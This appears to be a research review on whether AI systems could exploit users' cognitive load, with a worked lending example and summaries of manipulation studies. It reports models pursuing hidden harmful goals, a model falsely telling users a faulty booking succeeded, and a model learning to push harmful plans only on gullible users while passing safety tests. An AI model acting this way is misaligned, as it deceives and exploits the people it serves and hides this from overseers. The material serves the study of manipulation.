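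The two papers' results conflict on which part of the complex conversation mattered. In the first paper, GPT-4.1 matched the human pattern better when the conversation kept only the instruction to remember something than when it kept only the arithmetic (0.429 against −0.086). In the companion paper, which uses a different measure and only the three status quo problems, the arithmetic gave a much better match. If GPT-4.1 were simulating the effects of a full working memory, we would expect more consistent results. Pilli and Nallur write in the body of the first paper that the models struggled to reproduce the effect of load unless explicitly told to act biased, which is a fairer summary than the abstract.

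### Why a model might misjudge people

Language models may overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Peterson, Sucholutsky, Griffiths and co-authors, 2025) compared models' simulations and predictions with a large collection of human decisions, and found that the models predicted more rational choices than people made. That fits GPT-4.1's initial prediction that everyone would take public transport. Telling GPT-4.1 to act irrationally didn't solve the problem, because it then predicted biases that people didn't have.

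These are also famous textbook problems, so the models' training data probably included many descriptions of them. Pilli and Nallur accept that the models may be matching learned patterns rather than simulating how people decide. A model trained on descriptions of many problems similar to the tunnel problem can predict a framing effect without modeling how cognitive load affects a reader. The loan comparison is less famous, so a model would have less relevant training data to draw on.

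A model can change how a choice is framed without predicting how anyone will respond. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane et al.) tested five model families on summarising and fact-checking news, and found that the output changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases. The loan assistant could therefore accidentally make loan B sound better than the lender's documents do, and the borrower would be choosing based on that wording whether or not the model had estimated her cognitive load.

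### What remains untested

The companion paper's 1,100 participants are the same people who faced the status quo problems in the first paper, so it can't serve as a replication. It gives more detail on newer models, which did not do better. GPT-5's best score for predicting individual choices was 0.615, compared with 0.685 for GPT-4.1. The reason is unclear, and the result may not hold for models released since. A search found no independent replication and no test of the same task on models newer than GPT-5.

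No model in either paper estimated a participant's load, chose a wording because of it, or tried to persuade anyone. The experimenters imposed the load and assigned the wording in advance, and the models made their predictions after people had chosen. Participants also had no money at stake in their answers. The fixed script did not let them ask the assistant for the two totals, as an actual borrower could.

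## Which strategies could be fitted to load, and what detection would add

Language models persuade people best by giving them many facts, at least in conversations about politics. Someone under too much cognitive load to follow the facts might respond better to a simpler appeal, and a seller could then gain by detecting who is under load and changing tactics for them. Nobody has measured that gain, but with plausible numbers it is small on average and much larger for the people under load.

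### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.34 points compared with a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.60 points, or 27% more. Models did worse than with the simple instruction when told to use either of two well-regarded techniques, moral reframing (tying an issue to values the listener already holds) and deep canvassing (asking sympathetic questions about the listener's own experience).

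Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The strategies also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that adding a claim to a given conversation would make it more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing the volume of information directly. They compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in text chats about ten British policy questions. The strongest humans were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people's views by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then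 spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI, but its effect was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and speed. Its messages went from 294 words, sent almost instantly, to about 55 words, sent after a minute and a half, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Length and delay changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. But it is good evidence that the AI's lead came from how much it wrote rather than from better rhetorical skill.

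A lender wants a signature more than a change of opinion, and the strategies that best get signatures may differ from those that best change opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence that the conversations with larger effects on attitudes also had larger effects on behaviour. Facts can still change behaviour. In the last of the contests with human persuaders, an AI system that described what donations achieve got people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

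### Why dense argument might fail under load

At 240 words a minute, six messages of 294 words take more than seven minutes to read. Each contains nearly six checkable claims, probably more than a reader can keep in mind. She has to connect some of these claims to judge the case, even if she doesn't have to hold them all at once. A borrower who has already lost track of a fee will struggle to make those connections.

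How much this matters depends on why more claims are more persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point a particular reader cares about. Both explanations require the reader to understand the claims, so load should weaken the effect. But people might instead take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. That requires no understanding of the claims, so a reader under load could be persuaded as much as anyone, or more.

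Long, fast messages might also leave people less time to think of objections, much as the comic film did for the fraternity members. If so, dense argument adds to the reader's load and is more persuasive as a result. Opinions formed without much thought usually fade sooner. The researchers checked for this by contacting participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI worked by preventing thought.

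The participants weren't checking claims much anyway. Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of its claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. If people already check so little, load can't reduce their checking much, and the difference between loaded and unloaded users could be smaller than the older experiments with prepared speeches suggest.

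These trials did not impose load, and their participants were paid, whereas a tired borrower can close the page. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the 2025 trials, doubted that people would sustain such demanding conversations outside a survey. Loaded users may stop reading dense arguments, which would make such arguments less persuasive in practice.

### The dispute over personalisation

Adapting to load is a form of personalisation, and researchers disagree about how much chatbots gain from that. The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4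 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of shifting people towards greater agreement than human opponents without it. The often-quoted 64.4% is the same result converted from odds to a percentage (1.812 ÷ 2.812), and leaves out ties.

Neither figure shows what the personal information added, because GPT-4 also differs from a human opponent in many other ways. Isolating its effect requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds with personalisation (P = 0.07). The confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the experiment is compatible with both a large benefit and no benefit.

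Other studies do support personalisation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found across seven sub-studies with 1,788 people that messages ChatGPT wrote for a person's psychological profile were more influential than generic messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports mixed results for charity appeals. Personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of its two studies, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did consistently worse than generic ones. A system that misjudges a user's load could likewise persuade less well than one that ignores load.

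*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that tailoring might add more in a conversation than in a single message. The 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three ways, some of which used participants' own explanations of their views. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than one point. This estimate is by far the most precise, so it deserves the most weight for political argument. It may not apply to advertising, where a message can appeal to someone's personality without arguing for anything. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because they define personalisation differently. There was also little evidence until recently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one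 study that had explicitly personalised a model's messages.

These studies gave their models stable facts about people, such as age and politics, which affect only which examples to use. Cognitive load changes during a conversation and might determine what kind of message works. Knowing that a user is exhausted could therefore help a model more than knowing her age, which had only a small benefit.

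One part of the 2025 trials came closer to a load-sensitive system. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would persuade someone, given the conversation so far. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. If people's messages contained useful signs of load, the second model could have learned to use them without anyone mentioning load. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points for openly available models, but only 0.63 for commercial ones. But all the drafts followed the same strategy, so the second model could not switch a struggling user from evidence to something simpler.

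### Strategies that could be fitted to load

#### Simple cues

A seller who thinks a user can't follow an argument might give her something easier to judge, such as a confident recommendation or the assurance that most customers choose loan B. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists about twenty strategies for persuasive chatbots. Many of them, such as praise, building trust and pointing to what other people do, need no argument. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested the last of these on 480 people by having them watch another AI agent being talked into better eating habits.

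Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, point out that fluent language, a confident tone, quick replies and good manners are cues that chatbots supply all the time. In theory, these cues should persuade more when someone can't examine the argument. But a rested user sees them too, and they don't seem to explain the AI's success in the contests with debaters. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the humans in those contests, and adjusting for such words did not reduce their lead. Cues may also backfire with someone who distrusts lenders, especially under load.

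#### Repetition

People tend to rate a statement as truer once they have heard it before, and a chatbot can easily repeat a claim. For a user under cognitive load, the effect depends on which claim the assistant repeats. Repeating "loan B is the flexible choice" might make it feel familiar and therefore true. Repeating the total cost might remind her of a fact she had lost track of, which would help her reject the loan.

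Repeating whole conversations seems to have a modest effect. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians talk to the same chatbot about the same topic once a week for four weeks, and their convictions stayed fairly stable. The early part of each conversation encouraged them to challenge the chatbot's claims. A seller would not do this, so a more determined persuader might have changed their views more.

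#### Defaults and framing

An assistant could fill in the application for loan B in advance, or describe the loan by its monthly payment. Both can be effective, but load made little difference to status quo bias in Pilli and Nallur's experiments, so a lender would have little reason to detect load before setting a default and would do best to set it for everybody. They also saw stronger framing effects under load. If those effects are real, a lender would have more reason to fit framing to load, particularly when the favourable wording hides a sum that a rested borrower would work out for herself.

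#### Choice of moment

A system could keep the same message and wait for a better time to send it. Robert Cialdini's theory of "pre-suasion", as Chen and colleagues summarise it, holds that timing matters as much as content. The theory is about directing people's attention before making a request, and doesn't cover whether a time of high cognitive load is a good time to ask. It might be for loan B, unless the borrower misses the pitch or puts off the decision. A lender could also send its offers late in the evening, which is cruder than watching each borrower for signs of load, but much easier.

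### Adding load instead of detecting it

The assistant can create load in the borrower by giving her long or tangled answers. Pilli and Nallur imposed load with artificial puzzles, but ordinary chat may be demanding enough to impose it too. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) presents an interface with one-click tools that work across the whole history of a conversation. Twelve people compared it with a standard chat on healthcare questions, and rated their workload at 2.7 out of 7 with the new interface and 5.4 with the standard one. They saw the two side by side and presumably knew which one the researchers had built, so the true difference is probably smaller. The result is still some evidence that an assistant's design can change load without changing the task.

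A system can overload people without sensors, an estimate of their load or a decision about whom to target. Overloading is also hard to distinguish from bad writing. The most persuasive systems in the 2026 contests sent long messages full of claims simply because the researchers had told them to provide information. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that messages like these could leave people "drowning in information". A company that trained an assistant to maximise sales might unintentionally produce one that overloads its customers.

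The tactic can lose sales, because an overloaded user may miss the sales pitch along with everything else, or leave. Whether confusing users helps the seller depends on how well the offer would sell to people who understood it.

### What a detector would add: a worked example

Suppose a lender's assistant can promote a loan either with a detailed case based on evidence or with simple cues. The invented figures below show the share of users each strategy persuades.

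| | Unloaded users | Loaded users |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 30% | 18% |
| Simple cues | 20% | 26% |

If 30% of users are loaded, the lender can work out how each strategy would do as a fixed policy:

evidence for everyone = 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 18% = 26.4%

cues for everyone = 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 26% = 21.8%

Evidence is the better fixed policy, and any detector has to beat 26.4%. A perfect one would let the assistant use evidence with every unloaded user and cues with every loaded one:

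perfect detection = 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 26% = 28.8%

So even knowing exactly which users are loaded adds only 2.4 percentage points, or 24 more sales per 1,000 users. The imperfect detector from the discussion of typing flags 70% of loaded users and 20% of the others. With this detector, the assistant uses cues with everyone who is flagged.

| Group | Users | Strategy | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
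| Loaded and flagged | 210 | Cues | 54.6 |
| Loaded but missed | 90 | Evidence | 16.2 |
| Unloaded but flagged | 140 | Cues | 28.0 |
| Unloaded and not flagged | 560 | Evidence | 168.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 266.8 |

The adaptive policy persuades 26.68% of users, 0.28 percentage points more than giving everyone evidence. This adds fewer than three sales per 1,000 users, about an eighth of what perfect detection would add. Correctly flagging a loaded user raises the chance of persuading them by 8 points, but mistakenly flagging an unloaded user lowers it by 10, and these mistakes cancel most of the gain.

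To find when switching pays, let q be the share of flagged users who really are loaded. Switching breaks even when cues and evidence persuade the same share of the flagged group:

26q + 20(1 − q) = 18q + 30(1 − q)

20 + 6q = 30 − 12q

q = 10 ÷ 18 = 55.6%

Switching increases sales only if more than 55.6% of flagged users are loaded. With this detector, 60% are, which is only slightly above that threshold. If load were a little less common, affecting fewer than about 26% of users, switching would lose sales at the same detector accuracy. At 10%, the lender would lose about 12 sales per 1,000.

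More generally:

break-even share = loss per unloaded user ÷ (loss per unloaded user + gain per loaded user)

A seller can rely on a poor detector of cognitive load if using persuasive cues on a rested customer carries little risk, but needs a good one if the cues would annoy that customer.

### What would make the gain larger

In this example, avoiding false alarms helps more than catching additional loaded users. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 70% to 80% increases the gain from 0.28 to 0.52 points. Raising its specificity from 80% to 90% instead increases the gain to 0.98. The lender might also increase the gain without a better detector, by making the existing one more cautious. If a stricter setting flagged 40% of loaded users and 5% of the others, about 77% of flagged users would be loaded, and the gain would rise from 0.28 to 0.61 points.

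Larger differences between the strategies would increase the gain from detection even more. If cues persuaded 34% of loaded users instead of 26%, their advantage over evidence would grow from 8 points to 16, and the original detector's gain would increase sevenfold, to 1.96 points. Researchers know least about the size of these differences. Wei and colleagues found a large advantage for their sensing chatbot, but they can't say how much of it came from the readings. But if evidence persuaded 27% of loaded users, it would be the best strategy for everyone, and even a perfect detector would add nothing.

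Even a gain of 0.28 percentage points means 2,800 more sales for every million conversations. A small lender would probably never notice it, because reliably detecting a difference that small would take an experiment with roughly 390,000 people in each group. A large platform could run an experiment that size. Repeated contact also lets a system learn how a customer normally writes, which should improve its detector.

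If customers come back, the lender can also use the detector to decide when to make its case. In the example, evidence persuades 28.3% of the users the detector doesn't flag. A lender that presented evidence only to unflagged users, and waited when it saw signs of load, would gain almost two percentage points per customer if everyone returned. That is about seven times the gain from switching strategy, and it involves approaching people when they are rested.

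Overloading users doesn't help in the example either. If the assistant overloaded every user, it could persuade at most 26% of them, which is less than the 26.4% it gets by leaving them alone. But suppose the loan is so poor that evidence persuades only 15% of unloaded users and 12% of loaded ones, while cues work as before. Cues then work better than evidence on both groups, so detecting load adds nothing, but overloading every user would raise the share persuaded from 21.8% to 26%. On these numbers, the lender gains from confusing its customers when the loan is poor but not when it is decent.

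### Where the extra sales come from

An increase of 0.28 points looks harmless, but it combines a large rise among loaded users with a fall among everyone else.

| | Evidence for everyone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded users | 18.0% | 23.6% |
| Unloaded users | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| All users | 26.4% | 26.68% |

With the detector, about 17 more loaded people and 14 fewer unloaded people accept the loan for every 1,000 users. If the product is loan B, which costs $1,164 more than loan A, loaded borrowers pay about $19,600 more in total and unloaded borrowers pay about $16,300 less. A company that looked only at its total sales would see almost no change. Whether this shift is harmful depends on the product, since it would be welcome if the assistant were persuading people to take the cheaper loan.

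The burden is even more uneven over time, because some people are loaded much more often than others. Someone who works nights or looks after a newborn might be loaded in 80% of her conversations. Compared with the fixed policy, the detector raises the chance that she accepts any given offer by about 4 percentage points. For someone who is loaded only 10% of the time, it lowers the chance by about 1 point. If the company makes a new offer every month, the first person will buy about one more thing every two years than she would have under the fixed policy.

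## What manipulation studies of language models have found

Language models with a hidden goal can push people towards options that are bad for them, and most people don't notice. In one set of simulations, a model learned to give harmful advice only to the users who would reward it, which suggests how a chatbot might come to exploit cognitive load without anyone planning it. But these experiments did not impose cognitive load on anyone, so they show a manipulative chatbot's average effect on people, whatever their mental state.

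### How well manipulation works on people

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations. Some had to make purchases, such as a fitness tracker on a limited budget, and the rest had to deal with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, one harmful option was cheap at first but charged subscription fees that eventually exceeded the budget, much like loan B. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

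The assistant had three versions. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering people toward a particular harmful option and earned points for succeeding. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
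| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the hidden goal. The effect sizes in the results section match the 28.3%, so that figure is probably correct. The hidden goal has a large effect with either figure. Giving GPT-4o the list of tactics did not increase switching, perhaps because it had already learned most of them.

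The choices were hypothetical, so nobody lost any money. Sabour and colleagues screened out people with physical or mental health conditions, which was ethically sensible but probably excluded some of the people who are most often worn out.

In the emotional situations, people were somewhat more likely to switch to a harmful option later in the experiment (P = 0.06), possibly because they were tired. By the third situation, they had been through at least twenty turns of conversation. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people had become less wary of the AI's advice, which would explain the result equally well. Participants also seem to have chosen the order themselves, so they may have left a harder problem until last. The same pattern did not appear for purchases, and a single borderline result among many tests is weak evidence.

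Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro about one of three subjects. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, and in public policy, they judged a proposal from their own country. A comparison group read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model. The researchers then checked whether people's beliefs had changed and whether they would act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

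In finance, the model changed more minds than the cards and got more people to stake a bonus on their chosen investment, both with only a hidden goal and with added instructions to manipulate. In public policy, both versions changed more beliefs and gained more signatures than the cards, but had no reliable effect on donations. In health, the model had no reliable effect on behaviour, and without the manipulation instructions it strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the cards did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model more repetitive on that subject.

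Results also varied by country, with India differing from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. If manipulation varies this much between topics and countries, the effect of cognitive load probably does too, and an effect measured in a political debate would be a poor guide to the effect in a conversation about loans.

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate manipulation from fair persuasion. Someone who moved money into the safe fund after talking to the model may have heard a good reason to do so. Sabour and colleagues avoided this problem by making some of the options clearly bad, but this made the task more artificial.

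### Whether people notice

People who notice that a chatbot is steering them can discount its advice. The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues give the best evidence on how often people notice, because the 2,012 participants shopped in a realistic store and expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and compared five ways of promoting them.

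| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures how accurately people identified the promoted books. After shopping, people said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who said yes then named the books they thought the system was promoting. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% noticed bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the score of 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6% noticed bias, slightly more than the detection score of 9.5%.

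To hide the intent, the chatbot stopped using some of its best techniques, and its sales of sponsored books fell by about 20 percentage points. A seller would have to weigh those lost sales against the lower risk of discovery.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a small increase to a fall of more than 12 points, so they don't show that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants, so the comparison is a little weaker than a single randomised experiment.

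People who used the persuading chatbot were no more likely than others to swap their book for a dollar afterwards. When they learned what the experiment was about, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Most of those who had wanted to keep their book still did, so a customer's later satisfaction is weak evidence that she wasn't steered.

The chatbot wrote on average 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. The best predictors of a sponsored choice were warnings about the other books and flat descriptions of them. These are only associations, because the model chose its own techniques during each conversation. But if these techniques did influence choices, a shopper trying to resist them would have had to notice what the chatbot left out about the alternatives and remember several descriptions well enough to compare them. That should be harder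 under cognitive load, although the experiment didn't test this.

Some people in Sabour and colleagues' study mentioned in their comments that the assistant might have ulterior motives, though they were not asked about this directly. In the purchasing decisions, 13.2% of people with the hidden-goal assistant mentioned this, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had a list of tactics. The tactics therefore made the assistant more conspicuous, but they did not make people switch more often. Even so, 78.9% of the people who shopped with the assistant that had the tactics called it helpful.

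### What models do when nobody asks them to manipulate

The results so far concern efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, or how often the model attempts manipulation. They had another language model search Gemini's replies about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, guilt trips and false urgency. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one technique. When it had the hidden goal but no such instructions, 8.8% did, even though the researchers had told it not to deceive anyone.

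When models used manipulative techniques more than three times as often, this did not reliably change their effect on people's beliefs or behaviour on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while casting doubt on the person's surroundings and speaking ill of other groups were associated with more. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, so some of these associations may be due to chance. Still, counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to estimate how much a model influences people.

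The list of eight techniques also omits the tactics that would matter most with a user under heavy cognitive load. If the loan assistant mentioned only the monthly payment, or buried the total cost in a 400-word answer, it would be using none of the eight.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) studied conversations in which the user only wanted information or advice. They took questions from Reddit and simulated 6,000 conversations, with language models playing both the user and the assistant. For comparison, they instructed the assistant to persuade in some of these conversations. Without such instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique. The list of techniques includes giving logical reasons, which appeared in 68.9% of replies, so this result is not as bad as it sounds. Framing, which appeared in 34.3%, is more worrying. Only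 63.4% of popular human comments on the same questions used any technique, although people may have written less.

The simulated users had 15 ways of responding, such as arguing, correcting the assistant or venting. The models' persuasion techniques varied little between these styles, which suggests that models don't adapt their persuasion much to the user's state by default. Venting brought more encouragement and agreement, but the topic of the conversation mattered far more. In conversations about mental health, for example, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall. Sabour and colleagues also found that tactics varied by topic. Their assistant, when given a list of tactics to choose from, used false urgency in 3.0% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of those about emotional problems.

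This is mild evidence that models fit their persuasion to the topic more than to the person's manner. We can infer little from it about cognitive load, because none of the 15 styles represents someone who is tired or has lost track. Counting techniques would also miss other ways of adapting, such as leaving out a total when a customer is confused. Simulated users can also distort a model's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues generated extra conversations with simulated participants, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often than it had with real people.

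Poungpeth and colleagues found that the share of replies inviting the user to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%, when models were instructed to persuade. This could matter to users under cognitive load. A tired borrower, for example, may especially need an invitation such as "You can decide tomorrow."

### How training on user feedback can create a target

A model that doesn't adapt to vulnerable users today could learn to do so if a company trained it on what those users reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this could happen. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and repeated the following cycle:

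1. The model replies to thousands of simulated users. Its replies vary a little at random, so some are slightly more indulgent or less honest than others.
2. A second language model plays each user and decides how pleased that person would be. Very good conversations get a thumbs up and very bad ones a thumbs down.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes the model more likely to give replies like the approved ones and less likely to give replies like the rejected ones.
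4. The updated model talks to more simulated users, and the cycle continues until approval stops rising.

Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behavior. In one setting, it tried to book tickets with a faulty tool. The user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly to hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist for a user who said they were tempted to take drugs, and it learned to encourage the user to take them.

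At first, every simulated user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by including only some users whose approval could be won with harmful replies, whom they call "gameable". A short background described each gameable user as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and each of the other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice.

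An invented example shows why training produces this split. Suppose users approve of each reply at these rates:

| | Other users | Gameable users |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reply | 80% | 30% |
| Encouraging reply | 10% | 90% |

With 2% gameable users, the average approval is:

cautious for everyone = 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0%

encouraging for everyone = 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%

encouraging for gameable users only = 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%

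Singling out gameable users raises the average by only 1.2 points, which a company might not notice. But the training adjusts the model's replies to each kind of conversation. When a background suggests a gameable user, encouragement gets three times as much approval as caution, so the model learns to encourage that kind of user. The researchers found that it learned to target these users even when the backgrounds did not call them gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

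Researchers tried adding ordinary safety data to the training, but this did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk people out of booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training.

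When the researchers let one of the models write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it could easily reassure someone who relied on reading it.

### Whether load could be the cue

The same process could lead a model to exploit cognitive load only if users under cognitive load rewarded different replies than rested users do, and if the conversation gave the model some way to tell the two groups apart.

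The first condition is plausible. Cognitive load could keep the borrower from noticing a bad deal, much as the software hid the booking error. If she doesn't work out the totals, "loan B saves you $45 a month" looks helpful, and she gives it a thumbs up years before she finishes paying the extra $1,164. A rested borrower might spot the omission and give a thumbs down. Training would then favour misleading answers for users under load and honest ones for rested users. If rested borrowers missed the omission too, the model would learn to mislead everyone.

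The second condition is harder to meet. In the therapy setting, a written background identified the gameable users from the start, and it described lasting traits. Each conversation was also a single exchange, so it contained no change in the user's state for the model to detect. Cognitive load shows up, if at all, in signs such as repeated questions and shorter messages, which have many other causes.

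In the lending example from the previous section, this leaves a model much less to learn from. The detector there is right about 60% of the users it labels as loaded. Among all the users with that label, simple cues persuade 23.6% and evidence persuades 22.8%. A model trained on sales would therefore have to learn from a difference of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 60 in the therapy example. Reliably distinguishing 0.8 points from chance would take roughly 44,000 conversations per tactic with users labeled as loaded, which only a large platform is likely to have.

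These training experiments used only simulated people, so there is considerable doubt about whether their results apply to real ones. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials, the chatbots that chose among draft replies also relied on data from real people, but their average gain doesn't show whether they treated some people differently from others. Both results support the idea that models learn what works on people, but neither shows a model learning to detect a temporary state such as cognitive load.

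### Measuring change within a conversation

Most of these experiments compare people before and after a chat. *The Hidden Puppet Master* shows how much individual differences matter in such comparisons. Its 1,035 participants, from the United States and the United Kingdom, asked GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. GPT-4o had a hidden harmful goal for some participants, a hidden benevolent goal for others, and no hidden goal for the rest. Before and after five to ten turns of conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally a good idea even when the risk is high.

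Ratings rose by 3.3 points on average, but the standard deviation was about 22 points and the median change was near zero. Many people's ratings hardly changed, while some changed a lot. Cognitive load might help explain whose ratings changed, but so might many other things, such as how firmly people already held their views.

The researchers tested whether existing methods for spotting manipulation could measure how far people had moved. Of nine scores adapted from earlier work, only one, a rating of overall persuasiveness, was reliably related to the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.137. This agrees with the results of Akbulut and colleagues.

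The researchers then gave four language models the whole conversation and the starting rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46, which is well above chance but not very useful in practice. The typical error, which counts large misses more heavily, was about 20 points for GPT-4o and 21 to 22 for the other three, compared with about 22 for always guessing the average change. Adding people's personality scores and other personal details noticeably helped only one model.

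GPT-4o predicted too small a change in people's beliefs, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too large a one, and DeepSeek V3.1 was nearly right on average. These results don't support the abstract's general claim that models systematically underestimate how far beliefs move, and a seller using such a model couldn't assume that its errors ran in one direction.

Ratings taken only at the start and end of a chat also can't show when a belief changed. Suppose two borrowers both start at 40 out of 100 in favour of loan B and end at 60. The first jumps to 60 as soon as she reads the monthly payment and stays there. The second climbs to 75, drops when she asks about the total, and is rising again when the chat ends. If cognitive load affected only the moment when each borrower might have checked the total, the final ratings might not show the effect at all.

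In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked people's beliefs through a conversation and found that people fell into two clusters according to how their beliefs changed from turn to turn. It would be useful to know whether the same person can move from one cluster to the other when tired, since a fixed trait and a temporary state would call for different protections.

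They also found that language models with ordinary instructions to play a person did not reproduce the way human beliefs change, so they built a simulated person around a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that tracks what the person believes and is updated after each message. The failure of ordinary instructions counts against relying on simulated users, as Williams and colleagues and Poungpeth and colleagues both did. A model might learn to exploit simulated users with tactics that fail on people, or miss tactics that would work on people.

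### What the experiments leave out about load

Sabour, Akbulut, Salvi and *Puppet Master* each randomly assigned people to different chatbots, goals or ways of promoting a product, but none assigned people to different levels of cognitive load. These studies therefore can't show whether a manipulative chatbot works better on people under high cognitive load, even though their samples must have included some.

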